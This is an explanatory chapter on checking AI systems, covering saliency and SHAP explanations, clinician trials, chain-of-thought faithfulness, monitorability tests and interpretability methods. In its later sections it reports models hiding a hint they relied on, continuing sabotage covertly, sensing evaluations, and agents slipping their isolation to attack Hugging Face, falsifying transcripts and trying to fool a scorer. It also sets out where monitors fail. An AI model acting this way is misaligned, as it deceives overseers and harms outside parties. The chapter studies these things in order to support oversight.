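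An assessor can check for this problem by asking what replaced each missing part and repeating the analysis with two or three other replacements. If the marker ranks highest every time, the choice of replacement has little effect on the result. The replacements should look like parts of real X-rays.

### Explanations that disagree

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a bank runs SHAP twice on the same loan application and gets two different lists of important features. The only difference is the random seed, the number that determines which combinations of features the software samples. An assessor can run the software with ten seeds and increase the sample size until all ten runs give the same leading features.

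Different methods can also disagree even when each gives stable results. Suppose the invented tool's score rises with the marker's brightness but levels off at a brightness well below the marker's actual level. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it would give the marker almost no importance, even though removing the marker lowers the score by 0.60. The assessor can resolve this by turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it. Dimming the marker slightly should leave the score unchanged, and removing it should lower the score a lot.

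When several explanations are correct, a company can choose the one that suits it. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. It does not tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man. To prevent this, the assessor should agree on the method and the list of features before anyone sees the results. The assessor can also change only the recorded gender in many applications and compare the decisions, though a model may still infer gender from other facts.

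### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects in the picture, but it could do that without reflecting anything the model had learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Random weights hold nothing the network learned, so a heatmap that explains the trained network should change.

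They illustrate the reasoning with a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from inputs x₁ and x₂. The gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on it changes whenever the weights do. But some popular methods alter the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo's group found guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM to be independent of the weights. The group also proposed training a second network on shuffled labels, so that it has no real pattern to learn, and checking that its heatmaps differ from the original network's.

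Later work complicated these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave gradients unaltered do respond to random weights, but that the test's outcome depends partly on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that it also depends on the task. Its tests used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained networks and produced visibly different maps for a random one, so it passed the test. If a picture contains only one object, heatmaps for trained and random networks may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight.

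Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, randomises a network's layers in turn and measures how closely the ranking of points in the new heatmap correlates with the original ranking. A buyer without the weights can ask the vendor for this correlation. A value near 1 would be a reason to distrust the heatmaps, at least until the vendor had repeated the test on images with several objects.

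Passing the test does not show that a highlighted feature matters to the model's decision. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. It appeared on half of each in a second version and on none in a third.

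The networks with the shortcut did rely on it. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers applied five attribution methods to all the networks and measured how much importance each method gave to the watermarked area compared with the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal during training explained at most 3%.

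The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training, much as a simple edge-finding program would. They gave watermarks less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter points, another sign that the result depended on the picture's appearance. Some of the importance may have been justified, because an unfamiliar watermark can worsen a network's predictions. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half of the pictures had one. But this effect was much smaller than the effect on the networks that had learned the shortcut, and the heatmaps barely showed the difference.

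If a heatmap highlights the scanner marker, the hospital has reason to investigate but should not conclude that the tool relies on it. A developer can train a comparison model on data in which the marker is equally common among urgent and other patients, and see whether its heatmaps look different. A buyer can test whether the tool relies on the marker by masking it or moving it to other images.

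### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even an accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the likely cause.

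The clinicians assessed two cases without AI. For six others, they saw predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as heatmaps on the X-rays. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

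| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps appeared to recover about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit, though even a 7.2-point gain would leave much of the harm. Some later writers have read too much into the trial. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with heatmaps in a passage about transparency doing harm, but accuracy fell further without them.

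More recent trials have also found that people gain more from AI predictions than from the explanations that come with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

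In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, with 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimates and 14.3 days when explanations were added. The last change was not statistically significant, and practice might account for some of it. The clinicians grew slightly more confident with explanations, but some became less accurate. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The study was too small to show which clinicians benefit from explanations.

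Neither of these studies reports separately on cases where the AI was wrong, which matter most for catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) does. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. A random half also read short written explanations. People who read explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

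Overall accuracy rose by about three points, to 65.4%, because the advice was mostly right and people followed it more. They would have scored 75% by following it every time. These results give no evidence that the explanations helped them recognise mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's predictions from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. This made participants 4.9 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice but 6.1 points less likely to reject wrong advice. If people behaved the same way with a worse model, the display would reduce their accuracy once the model was right less than about 55% of the time. A benefit measured with a good model may therefore disappear when the model is used where its shortcuts fail.

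Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right in about 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, both before and after they read an explanation. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026). Of these, 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet 50% trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The survey had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so we can't say whether the explanations increased that trust.

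Some experiments are more favourable to explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Julian Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. They were also better at following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation tested improved people's decisions.

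Other favourable results are weaker evidence. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps, but they had already read the same scans once without them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it does not show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

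These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. A heatmap that marks a suspected lesion shows a radiologist where to look to check whether it is there. When a heatmap highlights bones, a clinician has to realise that the model is responding to age, decide that this is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, and reject the prediction. Jabbour's participants were also not radiologists, and no trial here varied only how easy the explanation was to check, so the reason for the difference remains a guess. A hospital that wants to show heatmaps to its staff should test them on cases that include some the tool is known to get wrong, and compare how those staff perform with how others do when they see only the scores.

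### Interpretable models or explanations added afterwards

The methods so far are all *post hoc*, meaning that they are applied to models that were not designed to be understood. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable by design. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, she says that heatmaps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

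Her argument shows that a simple explanation is incomplete, but the explanation can still be true. For example, the statement "Masking the marker lowers this score from 0.85 to 0.25" leaves out nearly everything about the network but still answers the hospital's question about one patient. Her criticism of heatmaps is stronger, because the cats-and-dogs experiment suggests that some heatmaps do not even show "where the network is looking".

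The pneumonia project supports her alternative, since Caruana's readable model was about as accurate as the neural networks and doctors could spot its mistakes. Readable models are harder to build for X-rays, because a model has to build features from millions of pixels before anyone can read a rule about them. Nicolson and colleagues tested a partly interpretable model that estimates a fetus's age by comparing parts of a scan with parts of its training images. Some clinicians found the explanations helpful, but others found them confusing, and accuracy did not improve significantly. An interpretable design may therefore help developers and assessors, who have time to study a model, more than clinicians who are making a decision.

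Robbins (2025), in *When Is Explainable AI Useful?*, compares post hoc explanations to translations from a language nobody can read. He argues that we need them only when we don't understand the complicated pattern a model has found, and that we then cannot tell whether they are correct. But someone who can't read a language can still test a translation by acting on it. An explanation that gives the marker a value of 0.60 implies that masking the marker will change the score substantially, which anyone able to mask it can check. Robbins accepts that explanations can suggest hypotheses to test. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) likewise calls for ways to falsify and measure explanations of medical models.

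Martens and colleagues are more concerned with the harm that poor explanations can do. A convincing explanation may lead a doctor to follow bad advice, and a confusing one may lead a loan officer to ignore good advice. Explanations can also reveal private data, help fraudsters avoid detection, or waste money. A card company that spends a cent explaining each of its 100 million daily transactions to customers who never asked would waste $1 million a day. Martens and colleagues still regard explanations as vital, but want developers to disclose these risks to regulators.

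Their examples are invented, so they show how harm could happen but not how often it does. The experiments only partly support their warning about wrong decisions. Explanations often failed to protect people from a wrong model, but neither Jabbour's trial nor the used-car experiment found that explanations made people significantly worse at handling wrong advice. Those experiments did not test for manipulation or leaks of private data.

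Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, arguing that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. Like Peters, they compare AI with human experts, whom we trust even when their stated reasons don't match their actual reasoning. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. They concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect shortcuts.

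Senoner's study supports this position, and Jabbour's trial shows that explanations can be of little help when a model is biased. The defence also depends on which inaccuracies we tolerate. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, when his real reason is that it threatens his job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but anyone who believes him will wrongly expect him to agree once the money arrives. Similarly, a heatmap that omits most of what a network does can still be useful to the hospital, but one that attributes the score to the lungs when the marker produced it would lead the hospital to expect the tool to work on its own scanners.

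One suggestion for reducing overreliance is to have clinicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's output, or wait thirty seconds for it. The hospital in the example could do this when a radiologist opens an image, but by then the tool has already set the order of the queue. To protect urgent patients the tool would miss, the hospital needs to test it on many images before buying it, both with the marker present and with it masked.

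## Reading written reasoning and activity logs

The hypothetical X-ray tool returns only a score, so the hospital has to work out how it reached that score by changing the image. Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and agents also leave logs of the files they opened, the tools they used and the results they received. An assessor can read both, but neither is certain to show why the system did what it did.

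A language model produces text in small pieces, each about a word or part of a word. It computes each piece from the text before it, so whatever it writes in its chain of thought can affect its answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. The model does only a limited amount of computation for each piece, so writing down intermediate results lets it solve problems that take more steps than it can do for a single piece.

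An assessor who can edit the chain of thought can test whether the model used a particular step. Suppose the assessor changes 340 to 350 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it relied on the written step. If it still answers 408, it may have corrected the error, or it may have already had the answer before writing the steps and not used them.

Training often rewards a model for a correct answer, whether or not its written reasoning describes how it reached it. Models also learn from human writing, in which people often justify decisions they made for other reasons. A chain of thought can therefore describe a sensible route to an answer that the model reached in a different way. Some products show users a summary instead of the chain of thought, so an assessor should ask which one the vendor provides.

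*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. *Monitorability* is how reliably a reader can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. An agent might delete a patient's file and give a false reason, which makes its reasoning unfaithful, but anyone who reads the log can still see the deletion. A perfectly faithful explanation could also be hard to monitor if it ran to 10,000 pages, because few readers would find the error in it.

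### The hint test

It is hard to measure faithfulness because researchers rarely know the real cause of an answer. The hint test gets around this by planting one:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A professor chose C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
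4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 50 of those 200. Its score is 25%. In most of the other 150 cases, a reader would find an argument for the hinted answer and no sign that the hint influenced the model.

Some of the 200 switches may be accidental, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suppose each question has four options, and the model also switched 40 times to one of the two options that were neither its first answer nor the hinted one. That is about 20 switches per option, so about 20 of the switches to the hinted answer were probably accidental too. The score should then be closer to 50 out of 180, or 28%.

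The tester also has to decide what counts as a mention. For example, "The professor chose C, but I will work it out myself" mentions the hint but implies that it didn't affect the answer. If 20 of the 50 mentions were like this, only 30 of the 200 cases, or 15%, would acknowledge the hint's influence. Testers could correctly report either 25% or 15% for the same model, depending on whether they count those 20 mentions.

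*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of this kind with six types of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. Anthropic's researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six sets of tasks, their reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

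Both models are old, and we can't tell from their scores how faithful current models are. The test also uses hints that a model can follow without any reasoning. If a task is too hard to solve without writing down the steps, the model has less opportunity to leave them out. A low score is therefore a good reason to doubt a model's account of a simple choice, such as picking one of four answers. It is a weaker reason to think the model could carry out a long and complicated plan without writing any of it down.

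*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a more recent test, in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, continue work in which small actions had already compromised a research project. An early version kept compromising the research in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did keep compromising it, its output was much more likely than the other models' to conflict with its chain of thought, which implies that it was acting covertly. Someone who read only the output could have missed this, which is a reason to read the chain of thought even though it is sometimes unfaithful.

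### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

To measure monitorability, a developer can give a monitor, usually another AI model, the records of cases in which a model misbehaved. The share of cases that the monitor detects is its *recall*. As with the X-ray tool, the developer also needs to know how often the monitor flags harmless cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with three kinds of monitor:

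| What the monitor reads | What its recall measures |
|---|---|
| Inputs and chain of thought | How much the written reasoning reveals |
| Inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results | How much the actions reveal |
| Inputs, chain of thought, actions and outputs | Overall monitorability |

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Reading the model's actions as well as its reasoning does not make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that a monitor with the full record, including actions, also does significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

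Astra can do much more without a chain of thought, which is one reason for concern. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. If an earlier model could do one-minute tasks without writing anything down, a tenfold increase would mean ten-minute tasks, and a monitor could check only the model's actions.

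Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. This is a drawback for monitoring, because text that a model can shape at will is less reliable evidence of how it reached its answer. OpenAI had earlier developed a test of this ability, CoT-Control, and was reassured that reasoning models struggled with it. According to Forkast, the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

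The cause is still unclear. Forkast links Astra's less readable reasoning to a change in its architecture, but OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the increase in control. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its chain of thought. The increase came mostly during reinforcement learning, as the model also got better at solving tasks without written reasoning.

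OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. This qualification is fair, since a model that can evade a monitor on request may never try to otherwise. The concern remains, though, because OpenAI's standard tests also found that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text and claims that it cannot, but the commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* considers that claim unjustified.

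OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its internal use and had each model continue them in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. The true totals would then be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all of the apparent improvement would disappear. The real gap in detection rates is probably smaller for highly destructive acts, because OpenAI found that a monitor can often recognise these from the actions alone. It could be larger for subtle misbehaviour such as deliberately poor work, which looks much like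 an honest mistake.

A chain of thought can also show when a good test result deserves less weight. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days and found that the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

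Written reasoning is less helpful for finding out whether such a thought changed what the model did. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation, and in some runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment. The model often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated, but AISI could not tell how far this influenced the attacks. AISI learned more about the effect of the instructions by varying them. The model made these attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

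Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so findings about how one reasons should largely apply to the other. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 has "stronger covert capabilities" than its predecessors, though Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to undermine its case that the model is safe. If a model got better at solving problems without written reasoning, it would have more room to act covertly, because readers would have less to check.

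Models can also recognise a test without saying so in writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model states from awareness that only internal measurements detect. Using such measurements, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An assessor who finds no mention of a test in the chain of thought therefore shouldn't assume that the model didn't notice one.

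### Checking an agent's log

An agent's log can show more than its reasoning because other systems write parts of it. Suppose the invented hospital tries out an agent that drafts a note for the radiologist about each flagged X-ray. The log for one patient might look like this:

| Time | Written by | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Image system | Agent opens today's X-ray |
| 09:14:06 | Detection tool | Collapsed lung: score 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5 |
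| 09:14:12 | Patient records | Agent opens yesterday's note: "Collapsed lung, drain inserted" |
| 09:14:20 | Agent (reasoning) | "The X-ray shows a collapsed lung" |
| 09:14:27 | Guideline library | Agent opens the section on chest drains |
| 09:14:35 | Agent (draft) | "Today's X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The guideline recommends a second drain." |

The reviewer should begin by putting the entries from all the systems in order. This can be difficult because the systems' clocks may differ. If the clock in the patient records system ran 30 seconds fast, the agent would appear to have opened yesterday's note after finishing its draft, and the reviewer would wrongly rule out the note as a source. The reviewer can measure the difference between two clocks by comparing the times both systems recorded for the same event, such as the agent logging in.

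Once the order is settled, the reviewer can compare the agent's stated reasons with its actions. The agent attributes the diagnosis to today's X-ray, but the detection tool had found no collapse, and the agent had read a note eight seconds earlier that mentioned one. The diagnosis probably came from the note. To check, the hospital can run the agent several times with the note and several times without it. If the diagnosis appears only with the note, the agent is repeating yesterday's finding as though it were today's, which could lead a doctor to think the drain had failed.

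The reviewer should also look for actions that the agent claims to have taken but that do not appear in the log. A draft that compares today's X-ray with last month's is suspect if the image system has no record of the agent opening the earlier one.

The reviewer should next take each tool result from the tool's own log, since the agent may have copied it wrongly, and check whether the result was right. Here a radiologist would look at the X-ray. If the lung has collapsed, the detection tool missed it and the agent's draft is correct by luck. If the lung has re-expanded, the tool was right and the agent ignored it. The draft reads the same in both cases, but the hospital would need to fix the tool in the first and the agent in the second.

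Last, the reviewer should check whether each source the agent cites exists, whether the agent opened it, and whether the cited passage supports the sentence in the draft. In this example, the guideline is real and the agent opened it, but it might recommend a second drain only when the first has failed. The citation would then look sound to a radiologist who did not check it.

Assessors should score these checks separately. Suppose a sample of drafts contains 40 citations, of which 38 are to sources that exist, 34 to sources the agent opened, and 29 to passages that support the text. An assessor who checked only whether the sources existed would report 95%, but a doctor could rely on only about 73% of the citations. Even a citation that supports the text may not show where the agent got its answer, because the agent could have decided on the answer first and looked for a source afterwards.

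Fan and colleagues' framework for evaluating medical agents has six parts, including process reliability and traceability of evidence, which are separate from how well the agent performs its task.

The hospital will not have time to check every log in this way. It should read a random sample to estimate how often each fault occurs, and also read any log that looks suspicious, for instance because the agent finished unusually fast. It should calculate rates for the two groups separately. If faults appear in 3 of 100 random logs and 12 of 20 suspicious ones, the best estimate for ordinary use is 3%, not the 12.5% found by combining the groups.

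### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

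*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. They had planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back so that it could clarify how it had put together the data and give them a fuller set of transcripts.

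By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and chain of thought from one agent's run. Every transcript was extremely long. If all three had read transcripts for ten hours a day on all six days, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript and no time for the messages.

They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. An automated classifier sorted the messages by purpose, but it was so poor at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators merged the two categories.

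The human investigators made mistakes too. They saw the word "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had been shorter, they might have published the misunderstanding.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents that attacked another company during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way, so they were looking for a general method of fooling it.

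The attack was consistent with either motive, so the investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to tell which one the agents had. The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. But a chain of thought can be an accurate record of a false belief. The agents were trying to get around a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up, and someone who relied on the transcripts alone would have believed that it existed.

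Some of the transcripts were also unreliable records of what the agents did, because the agents expected the scorer to read them and looked for ways to falsify them. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, a figure that excludes any they missed. The case is a strong argument for keeping a second set of logs on systems that the agents cannot change, so that reviewers can compare those logs with the transcripts.

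Readers of the published report can check only part of this evidence. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty word for word, so they had to paraphrase others. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

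Mother Jones doubts that the study was complete. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators list much the same limitations. These limitations affect some findings more than others. Misreading a few transcripts would hardly change the conclusion that hundreds of agents took part, but the account of the agents' motive depends much more on how people and AI agents interpreted the reasoning. In a post reproduced by The Code, one investigator judged that the team had reached a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. The investigator also wrote that the team had no strong reason to think that the AI agents helping them would sabotage the investigation. Future investigators may not be able to assume this if their AI assistants are similar to the models they are investigating.

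The transcripts also do not show why training produced agents that would behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a fuller inquiry should cover, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and it would need training records as well as the incident logs.

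## Examining the model's internals

A transcript records what a model wrote and did, but not its activations, the values that its units computed while producing that output. Activations change with each input, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *mechanistic interpretability* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most of the field's methods start from activations.

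An assessor with white-box access to the invented X-ray tool could run an image through it and save one layer's activations as a list of numbers, h. The list may contain thousands of numbers, and someone then has to connect them to things people recognise.

### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values to detect some property. A *linear probe* computes

score = w · h + b,

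where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. A score above zero means that the probe predicts the property is present. The numbers in w and b belong to the probe, and training it leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose a layer of the invented tool has only three units, and an assessor has trained a probe for the portable-scanner marker, with w = (1.5, −1, 2) and b = −1. An X-ray with activations h = (2, 1, 0.5) scores 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the probe predicts that the marker is present. Another X-ray, with h = (0.5, 1, 0.2), scores 0.75 − 1 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.85, so the probe predicts that the marker is absent.

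To find w and b, the assessor collects images with and without the marker, saves their activations and has a computer adjust the probe until it separates the two groups. A cruder method is to average the activations over many inputs that involve a concept, such as cats, and use that average as the direction to look for. Linear probes take little computation and often work well, though Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* introduces them as "the dumbest possible technique".

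The assessor should test the probe on images it was not trained on. If a layer has 4,000 units and the assessor has only 1,000 images, a linear probe can usually fit the labels perfectly even if they are random. A second probe trained on shuffled labels gives a useful comparison, because it should do no better than guessing on new images.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the marker, but not that the tool uses it. An early layer might register the marker because it is a bright shape, and later layers might not use that information. The probe could therefore be 99% accurate whether the tool relies on the marker or on the lungs. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

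### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to list what a layer contains without being told. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a set of *features*, each of which is a direction in the space of possible activations:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here d₁ to d_m are the directions, which stay the same for every input, f₁ to f_m are the strengths of the features for this input, and c is a constant. There are usually many more features than units. If ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, a common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

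‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

with no strength allowed below zero. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that most strengths are zero for any one input, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A layer of 4,000 units might get 32,000 features, of which perhaps 50 are active for a particular image.

Researchers had found many units in neural networks that responded to several apparently unrelated things. To explain this, they proposed *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction spread over many units. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many readable features from a one-layer language model. A year later, Anthropic reported extracting millions from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

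After training, someone looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and names it. If feature 812 of the invented tool is strong on portable X-rays and zero on the rest, the assessor might call it "marker". The name is based on a correlation between the feature and a kind of input, so it may be wrong. A feature called "deception" could respond to novels about liars as well as to a model's own lies. A feature may also mean something different when it is only weakly active, which the strongest examples do not show.

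Sparse autoencoders have disappointed many researchers. They can produce readable features even from networks with random weights, so readability alone is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, notes that they did worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. Seth and Sankarapu list several other studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether autoencoders are always necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that one common kind of unit in a language model describes the model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

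### Activation patching

*Activation patching* changes an internal value to see whether the output changes. The vendor of the invented tool already has a suitable pair of images: one urgent X-ray, which scores 0.85, and a copy with the marker edited out, which scores 0.25. The assessor can proceed as follows:

1. Run the copy without the marker and save the activations of one layer.
2. Run the original, but at that layer replace the activations of 20 chosen units with the saved ones.
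3. Let the rest of the network finish its computation, and read the score.

Suppose the score falls from 0.85 to 0.30. The 20 units then account for 0.55 of the 0.60 difference that the marker makes to this image's score. If replacing 20 other randomly chosen units lowers the score only to 0.84, the effect does not come from disturbing the network in general. Replacing the whole layer would be less informative because, in a network where everything passes through that layer, every later step would be the same as for the copy and the score would always be 0.25.

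This is causal evidence because the assessor changed only those 20 values and kept the image and the weights the same. With a probe or an autoencoder, the assessor only observes which values go together. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen compares this to studying how a mouse works, where researchers see which parts respond, then turn one off to find out whether the behaviour stops.

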